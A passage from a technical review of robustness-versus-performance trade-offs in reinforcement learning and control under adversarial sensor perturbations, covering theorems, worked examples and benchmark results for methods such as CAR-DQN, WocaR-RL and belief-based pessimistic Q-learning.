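Xu and Mannor (2006), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, also study agents that see their true state. In their main setting, the transition probabilities are known but the rewards may lie anywhere within given limits, and the limits for one state do not depend on the rewards in another. They maximise

λ · (nominal return) + (1 − λ) · (worst-case return)

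for every λ between 0 and 1. Because this is a linear programme, they can compute the whole set of best compromises exactly, and any gap between its two ends belongs to the problem.

One example is a machine whose uncertain running costs rise as it ages, until the owner replaces it. The policy with the lowest nominal cost, 16.79, has a worst-case cost of 29.28. The policy with the lowest worst-case cost, 25.68, has a nominal cost of 18.76. Choosing the second policy over the first raises the nominal cost by 12% and lowers the worst-case cost by 12%. Other policies fall between these two.

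The best compromise can require memory when the transition probabilities are uncertain too. In another of their examples, an agent can reach the same state by two routes. It then chooses between a certain reward of 5 and a risky action worth 8 nominally and 4 at worst. On one route, the agent reaches this state only if the transitions go badly, so the risky action's nominal value is irrelevant and the certain 5 is better than 4. On the other route, the agent always reaches the state, so with equal weights on the nominal and worst cases, the risky action scores 8 + 4 = 12 and beats 5 + 5 = 10. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot make both choices.

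### When the sensor is wrong

The most direct result in linear control on errors in observation is a theorem by Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*. They consider a vehicle that estimates its position from camera images. The vehicle's designers learn the size of the camera's errors from training data, perhaps collected in clear weather, but the errors may be larger in rain.

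The vehicle uses a linear filter, which predicts the next state and corrects the prediction by a fixed multiple K of the difference between the actual and expected sensor readings. In the Kalman filter, K minimises the mean squared error under the assumed noise (the nominal error). Al Makdah and colleagues define a filter's sensitivity as the rate at which its error grows as the variance of the sensor noise increases. They prove that, between the Kalman filter and a filter that ignores the sensor, the lowest achievable sensitivity always falls as the permitted nominal error rises, so greater robustness requires accepting less accuracy under the assumed noise.

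For example, suppose a quantity takes a new random value at each step, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a sensor adds noise of variance R. If the estimate is K times the reading, its mean squared error is (1 − K)² + K²R, and the sensitivity of that error to R is K². If the designer expects R = 1, the Kalman filter uses K = 0.5 and has an error of 0.50. Reducing K to 0.4 raises the error to 0.52. But if R turns out to be 4, the error is 1.25 with K = 0.5 and 1.00 with K = 0.4.

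The theorem assumes a stable linear system with known dynamics, normally distributed noise and a filter whose K never changes. The fixed K matters because a filter tuned for R = 4 would use K = 0.2 and reduce the error to 0.80. The theorem's adversary changes the variance of the noise, and sensitivity measures the average effect of that change, whereas an SA-MDP adversary picks the most harmful reading at each step.

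Al Makdah and colleagues tested the idea beyond these assumptions in a simulated vehicle that follows a path. The controller using the Kalman filter followed the path more closely with the expected noise, but the one using a robust filter did better when the noise variance was 25 times larger. They also compared six filters using camera errors in clear and rainy weather from the driving simulator CARLA. The most accurate filter was still the most sensitive, even though these errors were not normally distributed. These results support the theorem's wider relevance but don't prove it for vehicle control.

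Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, extended their bounds to filters that face a worst-case adversary. One set of bounds still covers only pushes to the state. Another covers false readings, but only when the state and the measurement are each a single number:

y = c x + noise + δ.

The number c determines how much the sensor reading changes when the state changes. The robust filter's extra nominal error grows as c approaches zero, since the reading then contains less information about the state. In a numerical example, the lower bound on this extra error closely followed the true value, while the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high. The upper bound is therefore useful for identifying systems where robustness adds a lot of nominal error, but not for predicting how much it adds.

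These bounds assume an adversary whose average squared disturbance over time is limited, so it can make a few large disturbances if it keeps the rest small. The usual SA-MDP adversary has a fixed limit at every step, so the numbers from one problem do not apply to the other.

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) addresses whether better analysis could remove the conservatism of robust control. Its method limits how strongly perception errors can affect the state. For a class of linear systems that must return to a fixed point, the paper proves that this limit is necessary as well as sufficient for its guarantee when perception errors grow in a particular way with distance from that point. In those cases, a less conservative controller could not have the same guarantee.

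### A theorem about loss is not a forecast of loss

All the linear results compare the robust controller with the best controller for an exactly known model. Real designs start from approximate models, and Lee and colleagues found that this can reverse the ranking of the two controllers. They simulated a cart balancing a pole, with a camera tracking one point on the pole. Lowering that point makes the pole's angle harder to infer, and in a linear model of the cart it made the trade-off more severe.

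Controllers designed from this linear model were then run on the full nonlinear system, with only slight random noise and no adversary. The robust controller had a lower cost than LQG, which combines LQR with a Kalman filter, for all three camera points tested. LQG was optimal for the linear model, but the model was slightly wrong, and the robust controller tolerated the error better.

Robustness can provably lower the highest attainable nominal return, but ordinary training may fall well short of that maximum. A robustly trained policy can therefore match or exceed the nominal return of an ordinarily trained one without contradicting the proof.

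### The same conflict in classification

Al Makdah and colleagues relate their theorem to earlier work on classifiers, including *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019). Classification is a control problem with one step, in which the action is a label and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. The 2019 paper gives a constructed example of how robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited training data.

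Suppose a classifier must decide whether an object belongs to class +1 or class −1, which are equally common. It has one sturdy clue, a number that equals the correct class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has 100 weak clues, each equal to 0.3 times the class plus independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of the weak clues has the same sign as the class 99.9% of the time.

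Suppose an adversary can change every clue by up to 0.6. It cannot reverse the sign of the sturdy clue, so a classifier that uses only that clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. But the adversary can move the average of each weak clue from 0.3 to −0.3, which makes the weak clues look exactly like those of the other class. The accuracy of the classifier that relies on them falls from 99.9% to 0.1%.

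No other classifier can escape this conflict. An attacked object of class +1 has the same weak clues as an ordinary object of class −1. Only the sturdy clue differs, and each of its values is at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely for the attacked object. If the classifier answers +1 for attacked objects, it must therefore also do so for some ordinary objects of class −1. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so

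accuracy under attack ≤ 19 × (error rate without an attack).

A classifier that is right 99% of the time without an attack can be right at most 19% of the time under this one. More data cannot raise that limit, because the proof uses the true probabilities, not estimates from data.

The result depends on how much the adversary can change each clue. If the limit is 0.1, the average of the weak clues still has the correct sign 97.7% of the time. The same classifier then beats the one that uses only the sturdy clue, whether or not there is an attack. Both classifiers are simple, and as Lee and colleagues point out, these results do not carry over directly to control over many steps. Over time, an agent may gather evidence that exposes a false reading, or one mistake may put it in a much worse position.

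### When no training method can avoid the loss

The doorway example shows the smallest possible loss. Suppose the same reading can come from a clear path without an attack or a blocked path with one. Compared with going slowly, going fast gains 4 points on the clear path and loses 52 on the blocked path. A policy that goes fast with probability q at this reading gives up 4(1 − q) points on the clear path, and the attacker can make it lose 52q points on the blocked path.

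If the designer accepts an expected loss of at most L on the blocked path, q can be no higher than L/52. For any L between 0 and 52,

nominal loss on the clear path ≥ 4(1 − L/52).

With L = 5.2, the policy may go fast at most 10% of the time, and it loses at least 3.6 points on every such clear path. This holds for any policy that has only this reading to go on, however its designers trained it. A loss of this kind is unavoidable when four conditions hold together:

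1. The adversary can make two situations look the same, even to an agent that uses its memory and all its sensors. In a longer task, it must be able to keep up the disguise until the agent has to act.
2. No single action is best in both situations. Li and colleagues remove the conflict by assuming that this condition rarely holds in practical tasks.
3. The situation that rewards the riskier action occurs during normal operation. The three-state agent that always starts in S2 loses nothing because it never needs to leave S1.
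4. The designer demands more protection in the other situation than the best nominal policies provide.

The minimum loss may still be small. With a perturbation budget of 10 centimetres, 10% of the clear gaps in the doorway example are ambiguous. A forced loss of 3.6 points at each of them lowers the average over all clear paths from 10 to 9.64. If a trained policy with the same protection averaged 7 points on clear paths, the control problem would account for 0.36 of the missing 3 points and the training method for the other 2.64.

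## Could the loss come from the way policies are trained?

Li and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper on Q-learning that small perturbations almost never make states that require different actions look alike. If they are right, most of the lost return comes from training, and a better algorithm could recover it.

### If the best action never changes

Let Q* be the Q-function of the policy with the highest nominal return. The paper's consistency assumption is that, for every state s and every observation ŝ in B(s),

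argmax over a of Q*(ŝ, a) = argmax over a of Q*(s, a).

In other words, no allowed perturbation leads to a state with a different best action, so there are no ambiguous states. The optimal policy therefore picks the same action at ŝ as it would at s, and the adversary cannot change that action. The policy's attacked return equals its nominal return, which no policy can exceed. This proves the main theorem, that the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy.

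The 2025 extension, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, builds the assumption into its definition of the adversary, who may report only states that have the same best action as the true state. The theorem then holds by definition, and its practical value depends on whether real attackers are limited in this way.

### Small average error, vulnerable states everywhere

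Ordinary training is already meant to find the optimal policy, yet it produces networks whose performance collapses under attack. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way training measures error, which the doorway example can illustrate.

For clear gaps between 50 and 150 centimetres, going fast earns 10 points and going slowly earns 6. Suppose a learned Q-function is exact except in five intervals, each a millimetre wide, at 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 centimetres, where it undervalues going fast by 5 points and so ranks it below going slowly. These intervals cover 0.5% of the range, so the average error for going fast is 0.025 points and the nominal loss is 0.02 points. But every gap is within 10 centimetres of one of these intervals, so an attacker with an ε of 10 centimetres can make the robot go slowly at every clear gap and lose 4 points each time.

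Limiting the largest error would prevent this. If every Q-value were within 2 points of the truth, fast would always rank above slow at these gaps.

Li and colleagues prove a general version using L^p norms. The L¹ norm averages the size of the errors, L² gives more weight to large ones, and L^∞ takes the largest. They construct a task in which a Q-function can have an arbitrarily small L^p error, for any finite p, and still have a harmful observation within ε of every state. Acting on this Q-function gives good actions in almost every state when observations are not perturbed. In the same task, a small L^∞ error confines the vulnerable states to a set of size about 2ε. The theorem shows that such Q-functions exist, but not that training usually produces them.

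Because Q* is unknown, training uses the Bellman error in place of the distance to Q*. The Bellman error is the difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. If the largest Bellman error is b, every Q-value is within b/(1 − γ) of Q*, or 100b when the discount factor γ is 0.99. Li and colleagues prove that a small average Bellman error gives no such guarantee in general.

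### Training on the largest error

Their algorithm, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN), approximates the largest Bellman error as follows:

1. It draws a batch of stored steps, each with a state sᵢ, action aᵢ, reward rᵢ and next state s′ᵢ.
2. For each step, it computes the usual target yᵢ = rᵢ + γ max Q(s′ᵢ, a′), using an older copy of the network.
3. It searches B(sᵢ) for the observation ŝ with the largest error eᵢ = |yᵢ − Q(ŝ, aᵢ)|.
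4. It weights each eᵢ in proportion to exp(eᵢ/λ) and updates the network to reduce the weighted sum.

Only the worst step in the batch counts when λ is zero, and all steps count equally when λ is infinite. The main version uses λ = 1.

The third step uses the target for sᵢ rather than ŝ because the simulator cannot show what would have happened from ŝ. CAR-DQN therefore pushes the Q-values to stay constant across B(sᵢ). This is a kind of smoothness training that also ties that constant value to the reward.

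The table gives the average nominal score and the score under a ten-step gradient attack with a budget of 1/255.

| Error that training reduces | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹ | 21.0 / −21.0 | 33.9 / 0.0 | 1,326 / 27 | 43,795 / 0 |
| L² | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 1,315 / 19 | 30,620 / 0 |
| L^∞, approximated by CAR-DQN (λ = 1) | 21.0 / 21.0 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 1,356 / 1,357 | 49,500 / 48,230 |
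| CAR-DQN, all steps equal (λ = ∞) | 20.6 / 20.7 | 31.5 / 30.9 | 1,326 / 1,316 | 40,890 / 36,760 |
| CAR-DQN, worst step only (λ = 0) | 21.0 / 21.0 | 31.6 / 31.5 | 1,308 / 1,289 | 25,160 / 24,540 |

On RoadRunner, CAR-DQN scored 13% higher than the L¹ agent without an attack and lost only 3% of its score under attack. Its nominal score was slightly higher than the L¹ agent's on BankHeist and 2% lower on Freeway. Robustness at this budget therefore requires almost no loss of nominal score in these four games, at least against the attacks tested.

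The results are weaker evidence for the explanation based on norms. CAR-DQN searches over perturbed observations and the L¹ and L² objectives do not, so the norm is not the only difference between them. The version with equal weights averages over the batch but keeps the search, and it still scored 36,760 on RoadRunner under attack. The version that counts only the worst step is closest to a true maximum, but it scored lowest of the three there. Most of the protection therefore comes from searching around each state, and the weighting improves it further.

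The two returns diverge at larger attack budgets. In the extended paper's main comparison, a CAR-DQN agent trained at 1/255 scored 49,456 on RoadRunner under an attack of that size, 28,588 at 3/255 and 15,592 at 5/255. RADIAL-DQN, also trained at 1/255, scored 42,162 at 3/255. Most of CAR-DQN's drop at 3/255 therefore comes from a weakness in the agent, not from a change in the best action.

The extended paper applies the same idea to PPO. On Walker2d, the resulting policy had a nominal return of 4,755, close to ordinary PPO's, and a lowest attacked return of 4,303, far above PPO's. On HalfCheetah, its nominal return was 5,053, almost identical to PPO's, and its lowest attacked return was 4,860. However, ordinary SAC scores about twice as high on HalfCheetah, so matching PPO does not show that robustness requires no loss of nominal return there. The Walker2d result also depends heavily on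 λ, which was 100 for the reported policy. Changing it to 10 or 1,000 lowered the nominal return to about 3,300 and the attacked return to below 1,400.

The theorem does not cover these robots because it assumes a finite number of actions. A walking robot chooses motor forces from a continuous range, and the best force usually shifts a little with every change in a joint angle. Exact consistency therefore fails almost everywhere, even if the resulting mistakes are small.

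### How wide is the ambiguous band?

Li and colleagues defend their assumption by estimating that the ambiguous states have a volume of around ε^d in a task with d inputs, which is negligible when d is large. They prove this bound only for a continuous Q* with a finite number of ties, meaning states in which two actions are equally good. They argue that ties hardly occur in complex tasks.

That argument fails for most tasks with continuous states. If Q* is continuous, a robot that moves from a state where fast is best to one where slow is best must pass through a state where two actions tie for best. If there were two or more inputs and only finitely many ties, some route between any two other states would avoid them all, so the same action would be best at both ends. One action would then be best everywhere, and the robot would not need its sensors.

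When the best action depends on the readings, the ties form a surface between regions with different best actions. The ambiguous states fill a band on both sides of this surface, and the band's volume shrinks in proportion to ε rather than ε^d. Suppose a task has ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and the best action changes when the first input passes 0.5. With an ε of 0.05, 10% of all states are ambiguous. If the only tie were at a single point, the ambiguous region would fill one ten-billionth of the space. If the boundary depends equally on all ten inputs, the band is about three times as thick, because the adversary can shift every input at once.

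The paper treats sudden jumps in Q* separately and notes that the set of jump points has zero volume. This is true of any surface, but the band around the jump points still has positive volume.

The problem doesn't arise in Atari games because their screens change in steps. When a ball or car moves by a pixel, some pixels usually change by far more than one brightness level. Frames that require different actions therefore differ by much more than 1/255, so there may be no ambiguous band. This fits CAR-DQN's results, but it gives little reason to expect similar results for a robot that measures distances or joint angles.

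### When a mistake in the band is expensive

A wide band need not cause a large loss. Suppose Q* changes smoothly, so that an error of ε in the state changes no Q-value by more than Lε. If the adversary reports ŝ, the policy picks the action that is best at ŝ. Both that action's value and the value of the truly best action change by at most Lε between ŝ and s, so the mistake costs at most 2Lε. Over a whole episode, the discounted loss is at most

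2Lε / (1 − γ).

In a smooth task with a small enough ε, the ordinary optimal policy is therefore nearly robust, no matter how many states are ambiguous. This also holds for continuous actions, and it supports Li and colleagues' conclusion better than the volume estimate does.

The argument does not hold near a collision, where Q* is not smooth. In the doorway example, the value of going fast drops from 10 to −50 as the gap falls below 50 centimetres. Many safety-critical states lie close to such a jump, since they are safety-critical largely because a small difference decides whether an action causes a crash. With an ε of 10 centimetres, only 10% of the clear gaps are ambiguous, but every blocked gap between 40 and 50 centimetres is. An attacker could make the ordinary optimal policy crash at all of these blocked gaps.

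Wei and colleagues' left-turn experiment suggests that a few moments can determine the outcome, since altering at most five time steps made most of PPO's turns fail. PPO's policy was a trained network, not the true optimum, so better training might have prevented some of those crashes. Li and colleagues show game frames whose best action stays the same under attack, but they do not measure how often an agent enters the ambiguous band or how much a mistake there reduces its return.

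Larger perturbations can break the assumption completely. A patch over the ball in Pong hides the information needed to choose the best move, and a lidar attack that erases the car ahead makes an occupied road look empty. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, an image-generating model changed the meaning of what the agent saw and sharply reduced rewards in several environments.

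A patch's size does not determine whether a failure comes from training, though. If the patch covers an empty part of a table, the objects are still visible and the best action is the same, however much the pixels change, so a robot arm that fails because of it has a training problem. If the patch hides the object the arm should pick up, no policy can recover the missing information from that image alone.

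### Classes that are well separated

A similar argument in image classification is supported by stronger measurements. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart images from different classes are in four standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. In a dataset of house numbers, the smallest separation was 0.094 after they excluded three duplicate or noisy images.

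Suppose classes are at least 2r apart and a classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. An image that moves by less than r is still closest to its own class, so the classifier is perfectly accurate with or without an attack of that size. The classes in all four datasets are far enough apart for the usual attack sizes, except for a few duplicate or noisy images. In the earlier example with one sturdy clue and 100 weak ones, they are not, because random noise makes the classes overlap.

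Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in these datasets comes from training. In their experiments, robust networks did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two robust methods and improved accuracy on both ordinary and attacked test images.

The proof requires knowing the full extent of each class, but the measurements cover only the collected images. Control adds another difficulty because its states can change gradually, whereas photographs of cats do not gradually turn into photographs of dogs. A robot approaching a wall passes through a continuous range of distances. If its best action changes from "keep going" to "stop" at a particular distance, the states just on either side cannot be well separated.

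Even when a robust and accurate classifier exists, the data may not be enough to find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a constructed family of problems. Each problem has a classifier with 100% accuracy under attack, and a learning algorithm can find one with 100% ordinary accuracy. Yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% accuracy under attack across the family. The label can always be predicted from one input that an attack can easily change, but predicting it from the more resistant inputs requires a rule that varies from problem to problem. A loss of this kind comes from limited data rather than from the task or a poor algorithm, and avoiding it requires more data or prior knowledge of the rule.

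### Do larger networks help robots?

In their 2022 follow-up, Lechner and colleagues tested whether newer training methods could remove the loss they had found in robots. They trained 456 models for three tasks, varying the size and design of the networks and the training method. As in their earlier work, the networks learned from labelled examples rather than from rewards.

For the driving task, networks learned from a human driver's recordings to predict the curve of the road from camera images. Adversarial training allowed changes of up to eight brightness levels per pixel. Each network then steered a simulated car through 400 runs, 100 each in summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. The training data covered only summer and winter. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road.

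Most ordinary networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. None of the networks adversarially trained with large budgets drove safely, although a larger convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did better than the small baseline. Adversarial training also caused many more crashes in autumn, so it made the networks worse at handling ordinary changes in scenery. The crash counts measure driving on unaltered images, so they do not show how much protection the training provided.

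The results on the gesture task were more encouraging. The table shows accuracy averaged over five training runs, on attacked images with changes of up to eight levels and on a new set of 459 unaltered images. ResNets are convolutional networks, ViTs are vision transformers, and AWP (adversarial weight perturbation) also disturbs the network's weights during training.

| Network | Training | Attacked accuracy | Clean accuracy |
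|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | Ordinary | 0.8% | 94.1% |
| ViT-Large | Ordinary | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| ViT-Large | Two levels | 67.1% | 89.6% |
| ResNet50 | Eight levels | 60.7% | 51.8% |
| ViT-Large | Eight levels | 58.0% | 47.2% |
| ResNet152 | Eight levels, AWP | 44.2% | 41.7% |
| ViT-Large | Eight levels, AWP | 89.7% | 88.9% |

With AWP, the robust ViT-Large had a clean accuracy of 88.9%. This was three points above the ordinary ViT-Large, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs, and 5.2 points below ViT-Small, the best ordinary network. The robust network's accuracy under attack, 89.7%, looks higher than its clean accuracy only because the two were measured on different images.

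At the same training budget, ResNet50 reached only 51.8% clean accuracy, so most of its loss was avoidable. Size alone was not enough, since ViT-Large without AWP did even worse. AWP was not enough either, since ResNet152 with AWP scored about the same as a program that always answers "idle".

Lechner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the harm to nominal accuracy outweighs the improvements by an order of magnitude, although combining more methods might eventually close the gap. The driving results support this conclusion, but the harm and benefit are much closer for the best gesture network. It nearly doubles the error rate on ordinary images, from 5.9% to 11.1%, while preventing most errors under attack. If the two sets of images are comparable, it makes fewer errors overall than ViT-Small when an attacker alters more than about 5.5% of the images. A robot that rarely faces attacks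 would do better with ViT-Small.

Larger networks helped little in the third task, in which the lidar-guided robot follows its operator. Lechner and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, to fit its data smoothly, a network needs at least as many parameters as the number of training examples multiplied by the number of inputs per example. For 2,705 scans of 541 distances, that is about 1.5 million. Increasing the network from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters raised accuracy on new scans only from 76.3% to 78.5% at the second safety level, and from 51.8% to 53.9% at the strictest. They consider 80% necessary for acceptable driving.

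The low scores at the strictest level look like the result of extreme caution. Three of the seven commands drive forward, and the scans are split evenly among the seven, so a network that never drives forward can be right at most 57% of the time. A less cautious controller could still satisfy the safety rule at every level by using the ordinary network and staying still whenever any beam reads 20 centimetres or less. This controller would lose little accuracy unless many of the labelled scans contain such a reading, so the training method probably caused most of the loss.

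### Removing weights from a network

Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, took the opposite approach and removed weights. They multiply together a measure of the size of each layer's weights to get an upper limit L̃ on how quickly the network's output can change with its input. They then show that

largest loss under attack ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε,

where α is the constant from Zhang and colleagues' bound and c depends on the type of policy. Pruning sets some weights to zero, which can never increase L̃, so the bound never gets worse.

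But lowering the bound does not guarantee a more robust policy. Suppose a network passes one input through two identical units and subtracts one result from the other. Its output is always zero, so no perturbation can affect it. Removing the second unit's output weight lowers the bound L̃ from 2 to about 1.4, but the output now changes with the input. Removing all the weights lowers the bound to zero, but the policy then ignores its sensors and is useless.

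Pedley and colleagues account for this second problem with a bound that has three terms: the original policy's nominal shortfall, the performance lost by pruning, and the remaining vulnerability to attack. Removing more weights lowers the vulnerability term but tends to raise the pruning-loss term, so they looked for a level of pruning that balances the two.

One study trained PPO policies with Zhang and colleagues' smoothness penalty, pruned them gradually during training, and compared them with unpruned policies trained with the same penalty. The best balance between nominal return and robustness came from removing 30–50% of the weights on Hopper and Walker2d and 50–70% on HalfCheetah. At these levels, the pruned policies' return under attack was 1.1 to 1.6 times that of the unpruned policies, with little or no loss of nominal return. On Walker2d, robustness collapsed when pruning went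 beyond 50%.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose each pruning level by its combined nominal and attacked score. The gains were also smaller and less consistent against attacks guided by the policy's value estimates, and the tests did not include the learned adversaries that had exposed weaknesses in other PPO policies. Still, pruning raised the smoothness-trained policies' attacked return without a matching loss of nominal return, so those policies evidently had some room for improvement.

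Pruning's success is consistent with the benefit of larger networks in the gesture task. Hopper's policy receives eleven numbers, so even a small network may have more weights than it needs, while the gesture network has to recognise a person's movements in 256-by-256-pixel images.

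## Can caution be confined to states where the observation is ambiguous?

Caution protects a policy only where the reading leaves the right action in doubt, but worst-case training often makes a policy cautious elsewhere too. In the doorway example, an error of up to 10 centimetres makes only a tenth of the clear gaps ambiguous. Several methods are designed to confine caution to ambiguous states. In published tests, they usually keep more nominal return than a rule that applies the worst case everywhere. But they depend on readings that the attacker can alter, so the attacker may be able to make a dangerous state look safe.

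### Uncertain states and critical states

A state is uncertain if the observation there also fits other true states, and critical if a wrong action there would lose a lot of return. A robot with a poor scanner in the middle of an open hall is in an uncertain state that is not critical. The top of a staircase is critical even for a robot whose perfect sensors leave no uncertainty.

Caution is worth the lost nominal return when a state is uncertain and critical, and the possible true states call for different actions. A method based only on uncertainty slows the robot in the hall, where mistakes matter little, while one based only on criticality slows it at a staircase even when the observation is clear.

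### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, developed WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), the framework behind the WocaR agents in the benchmark tables. It estimates how much damage the strongest attacker could do without training an attacker. Let A_adv(s) be the set of actions that an attacker can make the policy take in state s by choosing an observation from B(s). The worst-case value Q_w then satisfies

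Q_w(s, a) = E[ R(s, a) + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_w(s′, a′) ],

where s′ is the next state. If no allowed perturbation changes the policy's action in s′, the set contains only that action and the minimum has no effect. The estimate is therefore pessimistic only about states where an attacker can change what the policy does.

Training works as follows:

1. Convex relaxation bounds the policy's output over B(s′), which gives a set containing all of A_adv(s′). The set may also contain actions that no attacker could cause, and Q_w is then too low.
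2. An extra critic network learns Q_w from the same experience as ordinary training, so the method needs no additional simulator steps.
3. The algorithm gives each visited state a weight, w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a), which is the difference in value between the best and worst actions.
4. An update to the policy reduces the combined loss

L − κ₁ · mean of Σₐ π(a|s) Q_w(s, a) + κ₂ · mean of w(s) · max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)).

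Here L is the ordinary loss, D measures the difference between two action distributions, and κ₁ and κ₂ set the strength of the two added terms. The first added term favours actions with a high worst-case value. The second is a smoothness regulariser that counts more in states with a large w(s).

The weight w(s) is high in critical states, such as one in Pong where the ball was close to the agent's paddle. It does not depend on uncertainty. In the doorway example, it is 4 at every clear gap, whether the gap is 55 or 150 centimetres wide, and 52 at every blocked one. The full smoothness term comes closer to measuring ambiguity, because D is zero wherever the policy acts the same across B(s). But it also penalises correct changes of action, most heavily where a mistake would do the most harm.

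Liang and colleagues tested the method on four Atari games and four MuJoCo robots. Under attack from PA-AD, the learned adversary from PA-ATLA, with a budget of 3/255, WocaR-DQN scored 754 on BankHeist and 8,239 on RoadRunner, compared with 489 and 5,516 for SA-DQN. The two agents' nominal scores differed by at most 2%. Even so, WocaR-DQN kept less than a fifth of its nominal score on RoadRunner. On HalfCheetah, removing w(s) made the policy less robust, especially against learned attackers, and adding w(s) to SA-PPO made that policy more robust.

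Two recent papers adjust the attacks used in training instead of the penalty. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) varies the adversary's strength with the risk in the agent's current state, because an unrestricted adversary can cause learning to fail. Schott and colleagues use reward-preserving attacks, which leave a chosen share of the reward achievable. They argue that the agent can then learn to recover from misleading readings without abandoning the policy that is best when there is no attack. Both methods also select states by criticality, meaning how much is at stake in them.

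### Taking the worst case over fewer states

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations*, keep the worst-case rule but apply it to a smaller set of states. Their agent maintains a set M_t of the true states that are possible at time t:

1. At the start, M₀ contains every state within ε of the first reading.
2. The agent takes the action aₜ = argmax over a of min over m in M_t of Q(m, a).
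3. It lists every state that this action could lead to from some member of M_t.
4. It keeps only the states on the list that lie within ε of the next reading. These form M_{t+1}.

The learning target, r + γ · max over a′ of min over m in M of Q(m, a′), uses the same rule, so the agent learns values that match how it will act.

Suppose the doorway robot reads a gap as 55 centimetres, with an error of up to 10. The true width is between 45 and 65 centimetres, so the robot should go slowly. If the next reading is 62, the width must also be between 52 and 72. Only widths from 52 to 65 remain, all of them passable, so the robot can speed up. The set of remaining states, M_t, measures uncertainty, while the minimum over Q-values reflects criticality. If one action is best in every remaining state, the rule chooses it and loses no return.

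Calculating M_t exactly is impractical for images and many continuous tasks, so Sun and Zheng use two approximations. BP-DQN uses a recurrent network to produce 30 guesses about the true state from past readings and actions. DP-DQN, intended for video games, ignores history. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, to turn each frame into four cleaned-up candidates.

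BP-DQN was tested in a continuous grid world, where the agent earns 200 points for finding gold, loses 50 for hitting a bomb and loses 1 for each move. The table gives nominal scores and scores under PA-AD, averaged over ten episodes. The attack budget was 0.5 in the grid world, the length of one move, and 15/255 in the games.

| Agent | Grid world | Pong | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 156.5 / −35.9 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 34.0 / 0.0 |
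| SA-DQN | 20.8 / −67.8 | 21.0 / −20.0 | 30.0 / 0.0 |
| WocaR-DQN | −63.0 / −63.2 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 31.2 / 21.6 |
| BP-DQN (grid world), DP-DQN (games) | 163.0 / 177.2 | 19.9 / 19.3 | 28.8 / 28.8 |

BP-DQN lost no nominal return in the grid world, but DP-DQN lost 15% on Freeway. Sun and Zheng acknowledge that their method loses a little return in the games when there is no attack. A version with a faster diffusion model scored 31.2 on Freeway, a loss of 8%, so the image cleaning probably causes part of the loss. The original version is also slow, at 6.6 frames per second compared with 93 for the faster version and about 500 for SA-DQN.

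To test a fully worst-case rule, the researchers replaced M_t in their trained agents with random states from the whole ε-ball. Under a gradient attack, the grid-world score fell from 176 to −71. An ordinary DQN that used the recurrent network's guess without a worst-case rule scored 46, so both the guess and the rule mattered there. In Pong under PA-AD, the fully worst-case rule scored −21, cleaning the image alone scored 18.8, and the two together scored 19.3, so almost all the protection came from cleaning.

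These comparisons cover only performance under attack. The clearest evidence about nominal return still comes from Venkatesh and colleagues' continuous grid world, where the agent that used its past moves lost far less return than the one that considered every position within ε.

### Averaging over suspected states

A minimum gives a barely plausible state as much influence as a likely one. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, replace it with an average over a belief b, which assigns a probability to each possible true state. They define adversarial counterfactual error as the policy's value if the reading s_o is correct minus its value under attack, given the belief. Since this is hard to compute, they train on an approximation:

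δ(s_o) = R(s_o, a) − Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ E[δ(s_o′)].

The first two terms give the reward that the action a would lose, on average, if the belief is right. The last term adds the expected losses at later readings s_o′. Training proceeds in four steps:

1. For each reading, the algorithm samples ten states within ε of it.
2. It assigns each sampled state a probability.
3. It calculates the expected loss of reward for the chosen action, and an extra network learns the long-run total δ.
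4. The policy update favours actions with a high return and a low δ. In the DQN version, the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s_o, a) − λδ(s_o, a).

For a single decision, the score in the fourth step equals (1 − λ) · R(s_o, a) + λ · Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), so the weight λ acts like an assumed probability that the reading is false. With the published value of 0.2, the doorway robot would go fast until its belief in a blocked path reached about 36%. Under the worst-case rule, it goes slowly whenever a blocked path is possible.

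Belaire and colleagues offer two ways of forming the belief. Both assume that an attacker picks readings that change the policy's action a lot. A2B makes b(s) proportional to

exp( D_KL(π(s) ‖ π(s_o)) ),

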